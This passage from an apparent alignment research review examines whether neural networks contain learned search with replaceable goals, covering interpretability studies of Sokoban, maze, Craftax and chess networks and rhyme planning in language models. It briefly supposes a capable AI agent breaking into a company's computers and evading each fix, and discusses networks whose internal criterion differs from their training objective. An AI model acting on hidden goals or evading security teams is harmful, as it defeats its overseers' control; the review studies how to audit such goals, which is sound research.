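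| They are separable | Strongly | Weakly: the goal only has to be decodable | No |
| Tools can find them | Strongly, and well enough to write a new goal | Strongly, including unexpected goals | Weakly: other evidence may be enough |
| They govern behaviour in new situations | Strongly | Strongly | Weakly: what the audit finds must matter after deployment |

Retargeting fails if any one of the six premises is false, which makes it by far the riskiest of the three strategies to depend on. If, for illustration, each premise has an 80% chance of being true given that the ones before it are, the chance that all six are true is 0.8^6, or about 26%.

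Developers can also use interpretability for a more modest purpose. *Is Interpretability All We Need?* suggests a detector that gives a warning whenever a language model is simulating a character with an undesirable trait. Users can ignore the warning when a supervillain speaks in a superhero script they asked for, but if they want help planning a disarmament conference, it is a reason to discard the text and generate it again. The detector has to catch nearly every case, although some false alarms are acceptable. It would work even on a model with no search process and no lasting goal.

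### If there is no search process to retarget

Wentworth suggests in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that dangerous intelligence might require retargetable search, so a model without it might be less dangerous. If so, retargeting would fail mainly on the models where it is least needed. This possibility matters most if the second or fourth premise fails. He does not argue for it in detail.

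The assumption has some merit. A virus can harm millions of people without any planning, and so could Flint's script for taking over computers, but people can respond with a vaccine or a software update. It is harder to see how a system could keep finding new ways around their responses without working out new plans.

Harmful behaviour by a capable AI agent is evidence for or against Wentworth's suggestion only if researchers know enough about the agent's internals to tell what produced it. Suppose an agent breaks into a company's computers and finds another way in each time the security team closes one. It may contain the kind of search Wentworth has in mind, as he would expect, or it may rely on an enormous stock of learned tricks, which would count against his suggestion. The security team would see the same attack in either case. Supporters of the suggestion also need to know about the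 agent's internals, because if they infer a search process just from dangerous behaviour, nothing could ever count against their view.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* suggests that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, is very capable but probably doesn't consider many possibilities before it acts. But this is a guess about what happens inside the network. To give a real counterexample to Wentworth, researchers would need a well-understood model that has no search process able to accept new goals but still gets past unfamiliar obstacles in pursuit of something harmful. They could get weaker evidence by disabling what looks like a model's planner. If the model still got past new obstacles just as well, it probably didn't need that planner, although another part might have taken over its function.

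The suggestion is weakest for models that do search but can't be retargeted. If Shah and Xu are right about specialised heuristics, a model with a harmful goal could be hard to retarget because it was so good at pursuing that goal. A network that does no searching could also become part of a dangerous system if programmers combined it with a tree search, as they did with AlphaZero's network.

Even if the suggestion is true, it would seldom reassure developers, because failing to find a search process in a model doesn't show that the model has none. If Hobbhahn and Peigné are right that optimization inside networks is messy and develops gradually, there will be no clear sign that a model has started to plan, and the tools could keep missing its planning even as the model got better at it.

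## The Sokoban network: a planner that was found

Researchers have traced planning down to the weights in a network trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban. The network has about 1.3 million parameters, which is tiny next to a language model. It shows that people can learn a lot about a planner inside a network, though they may learn little about its goal from this.

### The game and the network

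In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies measure 10 by 10 squares, including a border of walls, and have four boxes and four targets.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network called DRC(3,3) to play Sokoban. The agent gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 point for each box it pushed off a target and a small amount for every step. Nobody programmed in a search algorithm or a model of the game's rules.

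The network's activations are laid out like the board. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square. A layer updates these numbers with *kernels*, small sets of weights used to calculate the new number at a square from the old numbers at that square and its eight neighbours. The same kernels apply everywhere on the board. The three layers run three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The network keeps its activations from one move to the next, so it can continue a long calculation over several moves. Hobbhahn and Peigné's argument against a distinct search module would need rethinking for this kind of network.

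### Signs from behaviour

Guez and colleagues judged whether the agent was planning by its behavior. The agent solved 99% of ordinary test levels, and it did only 3.5% worse when they put seven boxes on the board instead of four. They also made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave the network more computation but no new information. This improved results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%.

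FAR AI, a safety research organisation, later trained and released its own copy. Its 2024 post *Pacing outside the box* reports that the agent often walks in circles before it starts solving a level. When the researchers gave it extra computing time before its first move, 75% of the circles in the first five steps disappeared, which suggests that the agent had been circling to gain that time.

A commenter on the post asked whether the network uses the extra time to plan. It might instead be extracting more complicated features from the board, as a deeper network could do without search. Researchers had to look at the activations to find out.

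### Decoding the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained another copy of the network and used linear probes to look for a plan. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would push a box off it later in the level, and in which direction. A second probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. The probes used only the 32 numbers that a layer holds for that square, and they did far better than probes trained on the raw board. This comparison somewhat favors the network, because the raw-board probes were given only the square itself or a 3 by 3 patch, which is too little information to work out a route.

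The probes' predictions for a whole board usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues forced the agent to stand still for five steps, the decoded plan became more accurate with more ticks. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode its plans well. Both results suggest that the agent uses the extra time to improve a plan.

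The researchers then tried to change the agent's plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route and its direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The success rate was 90% to 99%, depending on the layer, when the routes were for the agent to walk, and 56% to 81% when they were for a box. With random directions of similar size, the success rate was 4% to 34%.

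In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on the FAR AI network, using difficult levels that nobody had designed for the purpose. Their probe for box directions scored 86.4 out of 100 on F1, a measure of accuracy. When they changed the probe's prediction, the agent's action changed to match in 49.3% of cases on average. The figure was 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success in any of them.

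They also trained a probe to predict the next target, which is closer to a goal than a route is. Its F1 score was 54.3, and changing its prediction succeeded in at most 13.2% of cases. The network's choice of destination was therefore harder to read and alter than its choice of route, at least in the form this probe could detect.

The 2024 study found little sign of search. It did not find a representation of each plan's value, and extra thinking did not help the network more on levels where A* had to examine more positions. The study concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value.

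### How the network builds a route

A year later, mostly the same group revised that conclusion after studying the network's kernels. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 of them, which they call *path channels*, store future moves. For example, a strong activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed right. The paper, published as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, also identifies the kernels that lengthen these paths.

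A level with one box (B), one target (T), an agent (@) and walls (#) is enough to show how the parts work together. The box has to go down two squares and then right three, because the corridor to its right is a dead end.

```
  Level          Right, early   Down, early    Final plan
  #######        #######        #######        #######
  #.....#        #.....#        #.....#        #.....#
  #@B..##        #.>>>##        #.v..##        #.v..##
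  #..####        #..####        #.v####        #.v####
  #....T#        #..>>T#        #....T#        #.>>>T#
  #######        #######        #######        #######
```

The two middle grids show the "right" and "down" channels at an early stage, simplified to one channel for each direction. An arrow marks a square from which the plan would push a box in that direction.

Kernels that take the board as input start short pieces of path at boxes and targets. The box gets one piece leading right and one leading down. The square to the left of the target also gets a "right" arrow, because pushing a box right from there would put it on the target.

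Other kernels extend each piece one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target. Weaker kernels add turns, so a path tends to turn only where it can't continue straight. Here the path down from the box meets the path back from the target in the bottom row, completing the route. Taufeeque and colleagues call these kernels a *transition model* because they encode where a push takes a box.

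Walls contribute negative values, which prune blocked paths. When the path in the upper corridor runs into the wall, the negative value spreads back towards the box through the same kernels that built the path, and removes the arrows.

The box's own square starts with both a "right" and a "down" arrow. The network selects one through a *winner-takes-all* mechanism, in which each direction strengthens itself and weakens the others, so the one that starts stronger soon suppresses the rest. Here "down" is selected because pruning has weakened "right".

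Leaving out turns and some details of the layer's arithmetic, the update for the "right" channel at position x in a row looks like this:

R(x) ← g( a·R(x) + f·R(x−1) + b·R(x+1) − c·[U(x) + D(x) + L(x)] + e(x) )

U, D and L are the channels for up, down and left. The weights f and b extend the path forward and backward, a makes it persist, and c sets how strongly the directions compete. The term e(x) is the board's contribution, such as a negative number at a wall, and g keeps the result within limits. The b term also prunes paths, because a negative R(x+1) lowers R(x).

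Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network keeps the later move in a separate long-term channel, which doesn't take part in the competition, and transfers it to a short-term channel once the first box has passed. Together, the channels predict moves up to 50 steps ahead. A few other channels pick out the move planned for the agent's current square and send it to the output.

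### Testing the explanation

Taufeeque and colleagues first tested whether the plan is in the path channels. They replaced what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps with values computed from the previous view of the board alone. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels the network solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The larger effect isn't just due to the larger number of channels, because doing it to a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%.

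They also edited channels to change the agent's next action. The 2024 probes serve as a comparison.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next move to the output | 99.7% |
| Channels that pick out the next move at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels | 88.1% |
| Box path channels only | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels only | 53.2% |
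| Activations, using the 2024 box probe | 82.5% |
| Activations, using the 2024 agent probe | 20.7% |

The first two rows give little evidence about planning, because those channels come just before the output. The box path channels are better evidence, although they outperform the probe by only a few points. The agent path channels have less effect because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

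Other tests targeted single steps of the mechanism. When the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, two equally good routes both stayed active, and the network did not choose between them. To test pruning, the researchers turned negative values at dead ends into positive ones. On one level, the plan then went through a wall. Across 512 levels, the change prevented pruning in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones, where competition between directions also removes paths.

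The researchers also used the explanation to repair a failure. The network can't solve some levels much larger than those it trained on, because its paths fade before they connect. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update the paths by 1.2 let it solve a level of 40 by 40 squares. With a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most also had a clear winner-takes-all pattern. But all these networks have the same architecture. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in another type of network that plays Sokoban, and in a DRC network that plays a simplified Pac-Man, but they don't describe a mechanism in as much detail.

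The account of the original network also has gaps. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels. They can't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan. The tidy extension kernels are averages over many channels, and most of the individual kernels shown for one direction don't match the ideal pattern.

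### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

*Pacing outside the box* had already called the network a mesa-optimizer because of its behaviour, while allowing that it might not behave like a utility maximiser. In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues go further and claim to have shown that an agentic mesa-optimizer exists, citing the network's planning process and learned value function. They contrast it with the transformers that learned linear regression, whose behaviour they consider "hardly agentic".

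The definition from Hubinger and colleagues requires both search and an explicitly represented objective. The evidence for search is strong. The network holds several pieces of path at once, extends them, drops those that fail and settles on one. But it searches differently from a chess program. It has no unified representation of future board positions, it plans for each box separately, and the pieces of path compete square by square rather than as complete plans.

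The evidence for an objective is weaker. What Taufeeque and colleagues call the value function is the strength of the activations along a path. Strong activations spread along promising paths, negative ones spread back from dead ends, and the strongest direction wins. The same numbers therefore represent both the plan and how good it is. (The network also has an ordinary value output, which predicts future reward and which training requires. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably counts the active squares in the path channels.)

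The reward used to train the FAR AI network included a penalty of 0.1 for every step, so a shorter route should have a higher learned value, but the path activations don't represent length. The researchers demonstrated this on a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. When they started the network with both routes already drawn in except for the last two squares of each, it chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter one. In normal play, the network still usually finds short routes because the extension process completes them in fewer updates.

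Taufeeque and colleagues call this difference benign, and in Sokoban it is. It is also a small, well-understood example of a network whose internal criterion differs from the one it was trained on. But the strength of a path is closer to a value estimate than to an explicit objective, because it indicates that a route looks workable without representing the outcome that makes the route worth following. The network is a convincing example of learned search, but it meets the other half of the definition, an explicitly represented objective, only if "explicitly represented" is read loosely.

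### Where the goal is

The *plan* largely meets the tests for a goal. Researchers can read it, the network uses it, it is stored in known channels, and editing those channels can send a box by a different route. But a route is a subgoal, and in every trial that Bush and colleagues counted as a success, the agent still finished with all the boxes on targets.

The goal of getting boxes onto targets is harder to find. The best candidate is a group of eight channels that mostly mark where the targets are. A researcher can decode the targets from these channels but could equally well look at the board, so the channels fail the test of being more *readable* than the input. The network does *use* the target positions, because paths start and stop there. However, the positions are only facts about the level. The network treats a target as a place to push boxes to, rather than another obstacle, because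 certain kernels start a "right" path on its left, a "down" path above it, and so on. These weights belong to many path channels, so the goal is only partly *localised*.

Whether the goal is *settable* depends on how different the new one is. Anyone can redirect the boxes by moving the targets on the board. Researchers could also try writing a false target into the activations. They would probably have to keep overriding the board input, since it feeds into every layer at every tick. But the kernels might well plan a route to the false target as they do to a real one.

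All these goals have the same form, "put boxes on the marked squares". The network has no place to specify a goal such as "keep every box off the targets" or "line the boxes up along the left-hand wall". An engineer could reverse the weights that start paths at targets, but the signals that stop paths there, and whatever the network has learned about avoiding hopeless positions, would still suit the old goal. The regression transformers had the same limitation, as did the network in *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, an earlier FAR AI project that led to the Sokoban work. That network can connect any two points in a maze, so it is technically a learned optimizer, but according to the post, its range of goals is too limited for it to help much in studying more capable optimizers.

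Moving a target leaves the network's skills intact, but the goal is *isolated* only for changes of this limited kind. To make the network minimize the step penalty by always choosing the shortest route, the obvious change would be to make activations weaken with every square a path covers, so that longer paths arrive with less strength. But the weights that carry this strength along a path also encode how boxes move, and paths that fade too quickly never connect, which is why the unmodified network fails on large boards.

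## Mazes, Craftax and chess: what probing and editing showed

The Sokoban researchers could read and edit the network's plan, but they found no goal they could replace with a different kind of goal. Two other groups looked for goals directly and tried to change them, one in a maze-solving network and the other in an agent that plays the video game Craftax. Several more studies examined whether a chess network represents moves it has not yet made.

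### Cheese in a maze

Langosco and colleagues, who trained the CoinRun agent, also trained networks to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. The most closely studied of these has 3.5 million parameters and takes an image of the maze as input. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner.

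In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to predict whether the agent would go to the cheese or the corner. They used about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", where the paths to the two separate. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using the distance from the cheese to the corner and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The agent was less likely to go to the cheese when these distances were longer. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

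The predictions show that the agent's choice depends on the layout, but an agent with one goal and a habit of moving up and to the right might behave the same way. Mini and colleagues also suggest that seeing cheese nearby makes the agent pursue it, because the straight-line distance matters even though the agent can't walk through walls. The evidence for this is thin, since leaving out the straight-line distance lowered the accuracy only to 81.7%, and its estimated effect was zero in three of the twelve other networks they checked.

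### Moving the cheese inside the network

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through these channels and picked out 11 whose high values follow the cheese when it moves. To test them, they replaced the activations in these channels with those from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the location of the cheese, along with some other information.

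The researchers then set one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, in a single channel, to a high value. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for squares close to the route from the agent's starting point at the bottom left to the top right corner, and less well in larger mazes.

To compare edits, Mini and colleagues took the shortest path to each square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities p₁ to pₜ that the agent gives to the t moves along it:

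P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

On mazes of 13 by 13 squares with no cheese, P averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These figures are not success rates. If every move had a probability of 0.647, the agent would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move about 1.3% of the time, or about 2.6% at 0.695, though it could still arrive after a detour. Putting real cheese on a square raised P more than either edit did, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

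They also made a steering vector by taking the activations for a maze with cheese and subtracting those for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, and usually had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze. Adding the vector made no difference. The vector worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position, so it seems to represent the presence of cheese in a certain place rather than a general attraction to cheese.

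Mini and colleagues describe the network's goal representations as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". The 11 channels pass some of the five tests for a goal. The network *uses* them, and they *localise* much of the information about the cheese. But they aren't more *readable* than the input, because the cheese is visible in the image, and they don't show whether the agent will go to the cheese or the corner. They are *settable* only to places, and only to some of those. The agent still finds its way through the maze after a successful edit, so the change is reasonably *isolated*.

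As with the targets in Sokoban, editing these channels changes only the network's information about where the cheese is. Later layers still turn that information into moves towards the cheese, so such edits could not make the agent avoid cheese or visit every dead end.

### Grafting new goals onto a Craftax agent

Craftax is a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, in which an agent earns rewards for surviving, fighting monsters, gathering resources and making tools. An agent with such varied tasks might benefit from a planner that accepts different goals. *Searching for Goals*, a study inspired by Wentworth's proposal, looked for such a planner in a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps of the game.

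The author first trained linear probes to predict which of several likely goals the agent was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the agent's raw observations, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make it clear what it should do next. Using the probes' directions as steering vectors didn't make the agent pursue other goals. So the supposed goals weren't shown to be either readable or used. Linear probes can miss a goal, but an agent has little need to store its next task when that task is obvious from the screen.

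The author had more success with the weights:

1. Train a copy of the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, for example only for killing cows, and penalise changes to its weights.
2. Find the weights that changed most.
3. Copy only those weights into the original agent, leaving the rest as they were.

Copying 500 to 50,000 weights (0.01% to 1% of the total) was enough for the original agent to earn as much of the new reward as the retrained copy. Other transfers of weights made it craft torches or build bridges across water.

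These results are limited as a demonstration of retargeting. Someone has to train a copy on the new goal before grafting anything, whereas Wentworth wants developers to write the goal in directly. The penalty on weight changes may also partly explain why so few were needed. The agent had already been rewarded for most of the new goals in the ordinary game, so the experiment doesn't show that it could pursue an unfamiliar one.

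The author also compared the weights that changed most for different rewards. If the agent had a general planner with one place for its goal, training it to kill cows should change mostly the same weights as training it to craft torches. The author concludes instead that the agent has separate sets of weights for specific goals, and no part that someone could redirect towards an arbitrary goal.

*Searching for Goals* therefore describes the agent as having "goal-conditioned reflexes" rather than long-range reasoning that can serve different goals. For instance, training it to gather coal may just strengthen heuristics (which some researchers call "shards") that already make it gather coal when some is nearby. A planner with the same goal would also work out where to look for coal and which tools to make first.

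This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment directly tested whether the agent plans ahead. The changed weights also show where training added a new goal, which may not be where the agent kept its old ones. The author calls the grafting results inconclusive, and the forum version of the study, *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, describes the work as preliminary.

On the five tests, the grafts are localised and the agent uses them, but they can set only goals that a copy has already been trained to pursue. It is unclear how isolated they are, because the reward for killing cows doesn't measure how well the agent still does everything else. The author suggests that agents based on language models may be easier to retarget, since they may have learned goals about almost anything from their training text.

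### A chess move two turns ahead

Like AlphaZero, the chess program Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a tree search written by programmers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studied the network without the tree search. The network has about 109 million parameters and chooses a move in one forward pass, yet it plays well enough for a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a transformer that treats each square of the board as a language model treats a word, so researchers can inspect what it has computed at each square.

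Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 chess puzzles that this network solves but a weaker version doesn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight on the square g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook checkmates by moving to h4. The researchers wanted to know whether the network represents the rook's move when it chooses the knight's. They count each player's turn separately, so the rook's move is the third.

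They first changed each position slightly, in a way that affected the strong network's choice but had little effect on the weaker network's. They then patched activations from the changed position into a run on the original, one square at a time. Patching the third move's destination in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability, so a reduction of 1.88 would, for example, lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest reduction from patching any other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the square they had changed, averaged 0.55.

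They also found an attention head that often moves information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting this connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero had a much smaller effect. Other heads follow the moves of knights, bishops or rooks. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, blocking the heads that match the piece making that move from using information at the move's destination reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. This suggests that the network works out what the piece could do once it gets there.

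Finally, a probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on an untrained copy of the network, so the first probe probably wasn't computing the move by itself.

The line of play is therefore readable, and the network uses it, at least in puzzles it solves that have one clearly best line. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

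### Looking ahead and searching

Searching requires considering alternatives and choosing between them, as well as looking ahead. A player who has seen the knight sacrifice many times may picture the rook on h4 at once, without considering any other line. Jenner and colleagues say they didn't test whether the network considers alternatives and chooses between them. It learned to predict the choices of a tree search, so it may have learned sequences that the search often found, without searching itself.

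*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied longer lines in the same network. The destination of the fifth move also affected the network's choice of move in most kinds of puzzle. The evidence for the seventh move was weak, since a probe predicted it only slightly better than a probe on an untrained network did. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues found also carries information back from the fifth move and, in some puzzles, the seventh. A network that had memorised separate rules for each distance would be unlikely to use the same head for several distances.

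But the head's role depends strongly on the kind of puzzle. It is most important when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and more important in lines that end in checkmate than in others. This looks more like a set of tactics than a general method for exploring moves. Cruz could not rule out that the network relies on sophisticated pattern matching.

Cruz also tested whether the network considers alternatives to the main line. Only around 600 of about 4 million puzzles were suitable. Among other conditions, the network had to give each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and be confident about how both lines would continue. Patching the third move's destination in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. Its choice therefore seems to depend on what follows each of the two moves, which is closer to search. But the probabilities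 of all moves must add up to one, so weakening one line makes the other more likely even if the network never compares them directly.

Later work on a newer Leela network also suggests that it processes candidate moves side by side. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used sparse features to trace how the network arrives at each candidate move, and found highly parallel pathways for different moves. In one position, the network gave a probability of 28.8% to a move that delivers immediate checkmate and 35.8% to a worse move. Lin and colleagues think the network may have given too much weight to defensive considerations involving one of its pawns.

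These studies show that the chess network can represent several possible futures, and that these representations influence its choice of move. They don't show that it generates new lines of play, drops bad ones and uses the results to decide which to explore next. The evidence for search is stronger in the Sokoban network.

### Finding the right move and not playing it

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the chess network can look ahead successfully and still choose the wrong move. They removed the contributions of the later layers to see which move the network would choose if it stopped early. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the network chose the right move at some intermediate layer but a wrong one at the end. Its look-ahead still seemed to work in these puzzles. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90%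 for puzzles the network solved, and patching gave results similar to those of Jenner and colleagues.

The later layers tend to favour safer moves. Of the puzzles where the network abandoned the right answer, 87.3% involved a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues steered the network in a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%.

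Aggressive moves are often correct in puzzles, so bolder play would help even if the network had never found the answer. In the general set, the steering solved 34.4% of the puzzles that the network had not solved at any layer. But it solved 62.4% of the puzzles that the network had solved at an earlier layer but not in its final output, so it probably recovers some solutions that the later layers override.

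As with the delivery robot's planner, anyone who knew only about the look-ahead mechanism would have mispredicted the network's move in these puzzles. The training objective doesn't explain the network's error, because the tree search that produces its training targets would have put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the right move.

The network also has a value output, which predicts the result of the game from the position it receives as input. In 97.0% of the puzzles where the network abandoned the right answer, this output gave a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. These ratings come from separate runs on the two later positions. When the network chooses a move in one pass, it doesn't run itself on each resulting position and pick the best. Someone who treated the value output as the network's goal would often mispredict the network's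 moves in these puzzles.

### A plan, a goal and a way to change it

| Network | Plan | Goal | Changing what it pursues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Found, with much of its mechanism | Target positions, also visible on the board | Routes can be edited, but researchers found no way to set a new kind of goal |
| Maze | Researchers looked for a goal instead | Cheese position, also visible in the image | Possible for some locations |
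| Craftax | No direct test | Linear probes found nothing beyond the input | Possible by grafting weights from a retrained copy |
| Chess | Future moves found in some puzzles | Researchers looked for future moves instead | Steering makes its play less cautious |

A plan doesn't reveal the goal behind it, because different goals can lead to the same plan. A chess program would plan the rook's move to h4 whether it aimed to win, to finish the game quickly, or to imitate strong players. To tell these goals apart, researchers would need positions where the goals lead to different moves. They might have to force the network into a lost position and see whether it tries to prolong the game.

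Researchers can also change what an agent pursues without finding a plan or a goal. Mini and colleagues redirected the maze agent without knowing how it finds its way, and the Craftax grafts worked although the probes had found no sign of a goal. Redirecting an agent to a few targets is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found a goal it plans towards. The evidence would be stronger if they could set a goal the agent had never trained on and the agent then worked out the steps it needed, such as making a tool before looking for coal.

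None of these networks passed such a test, but most of them had little reason to develop a replaceable goal. The Sokoban, maze and chess networks each learned one kind of task with a fixed aim, and Shah expected specialised heuristics in such cases. The Craftax agent had more varied tasks, so it is the fairest of the four tests of Wentworth's proposal. Its failure counts somewhat against the proposal, although an agent with 5 million parameters may be too small to develop that kind of search.

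## Goals and plans inside language models

The Craftax study suggested that language models may be easier to retarget than game-playing networks. Researchers have found plans inside language models and successfully edited some of them, but most of the plans reach only a few words ahead.

### Choosing the rhyme first

The clearest example comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the first line of a couplet: "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that writes one word at a time could improvise a sensible line and look for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could choose "rabbit" first and write a line that leads there.

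When Lindsey and colleagues traced an attribution graph back from the word "rabbit", they found important features at the line break, before the second line had begun. They had expected the model to improvise. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". These raised the probability of "rabbit" at the end of the line.

An attribution graph describes an imitation of the model, so the researchers also intervened on the model itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to write a line that led to "habit" instead. They could also get a line ending in "green" by adding a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. The same edits had no effect anywhere else in the text. The "rabbit" features contributed to the word "like" by activating features for comparisons, so the planned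 ending also shaped the middle of the line.

In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers added either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. It did this even when the word didn't rhyme. For example, the model continued a poem that began "There once was a bot named Claude" with "Who loved to chat like a rabbit". Here the edit changed the plan, but the new word didn't complete the rhyme, which was the plan's purpose.

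The plan also covers only the last word of one line, and nothing in the experiments suggests that the model has settled the words leading up to it. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the model may have improvised, or the dictionary may have lacked features for the words it planned. Having two candidates active at once is part of search, but the experiments don't show how the model chooses between them.

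### How common is this kind of planning?

Later studies used open models, and their conclusions seem to conflict at first. In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They made steering vectors that replace one rhyme with another, such as the rhyme of "sick" with that of "pain". They added each vector at a single point, either the last word of the first line or the line break.

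The second line then had the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed at all, except in the models that were worst at rhyming. The words before the rhyme changed too. After a line ending in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers also removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model supply the missing last word. Every model produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the rest of the line had been written to fit that rhyme. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning of this kind is universal in models with at least a billion parameters.

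Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, are more sceptical. They say a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it both to write that word later (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). Decoding a future word isn't enough to show planning, because a probe could also predict the later outputs of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which requires no plan.

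They found both kinds of planning in a very short task. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" because the next word will be "accountant". The study tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a". The largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and removing its features for the planned noun made it worse at doing so. Models of intermediate size often made mistakes, but strengthening their features for the planned noun made the right article much more likely.

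The same family of models did little backward planning when writing couplets. They mostly prepared the rhyme near the end of the second line, where features that mark the approaching line break caused attention heads to retrieve the rhyming sound from the end of the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the sound stored there, the larger models produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with an ordinary rhyming rate of about 60%. But the words the models wrote before it did not clearly make the new rhyme easier to reach.

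This explains part of the conflict. Steering at the last word of the first line will change the rhyme even in a model that looks back at that word only when it needs a rhyme, so it doesn't show that the model chose an ending in advance. The studies still differ over whether small models choose words that lead up to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen's test may be harder to pass, because they kept steering the model while it completed each line, which pushed it towards the new rhyme regardless of the earlier words.

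Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguished the information a model has at the line break in a rhyming couplet from the information it uses there. They studied Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. Linear probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme word, and their advantage over probes placed one word later was greatest in the largest models. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. This produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples from Gemma-3-27B but had almost no effect on the other models, which still relied on the last word of the first line for the rhyme.

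The estimate for Gemma comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a confidence interval of 48% to 78%, but the difference from the other models is large. In Gemma, five attention heads move most of the information to the line break at around layer 30. Patching only what these heads carried from the rhyming word made Gemma produce the other rhyme in 57% of samples.

The largest Llama model, for example, contains information that a probe can read but the model does not use. An auditor who probed its line break could conclude that the model had planned its rhyme there, yet editing that supposed plan would change almost nothing. Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may collect information from the rhyming word that no later computation uses.

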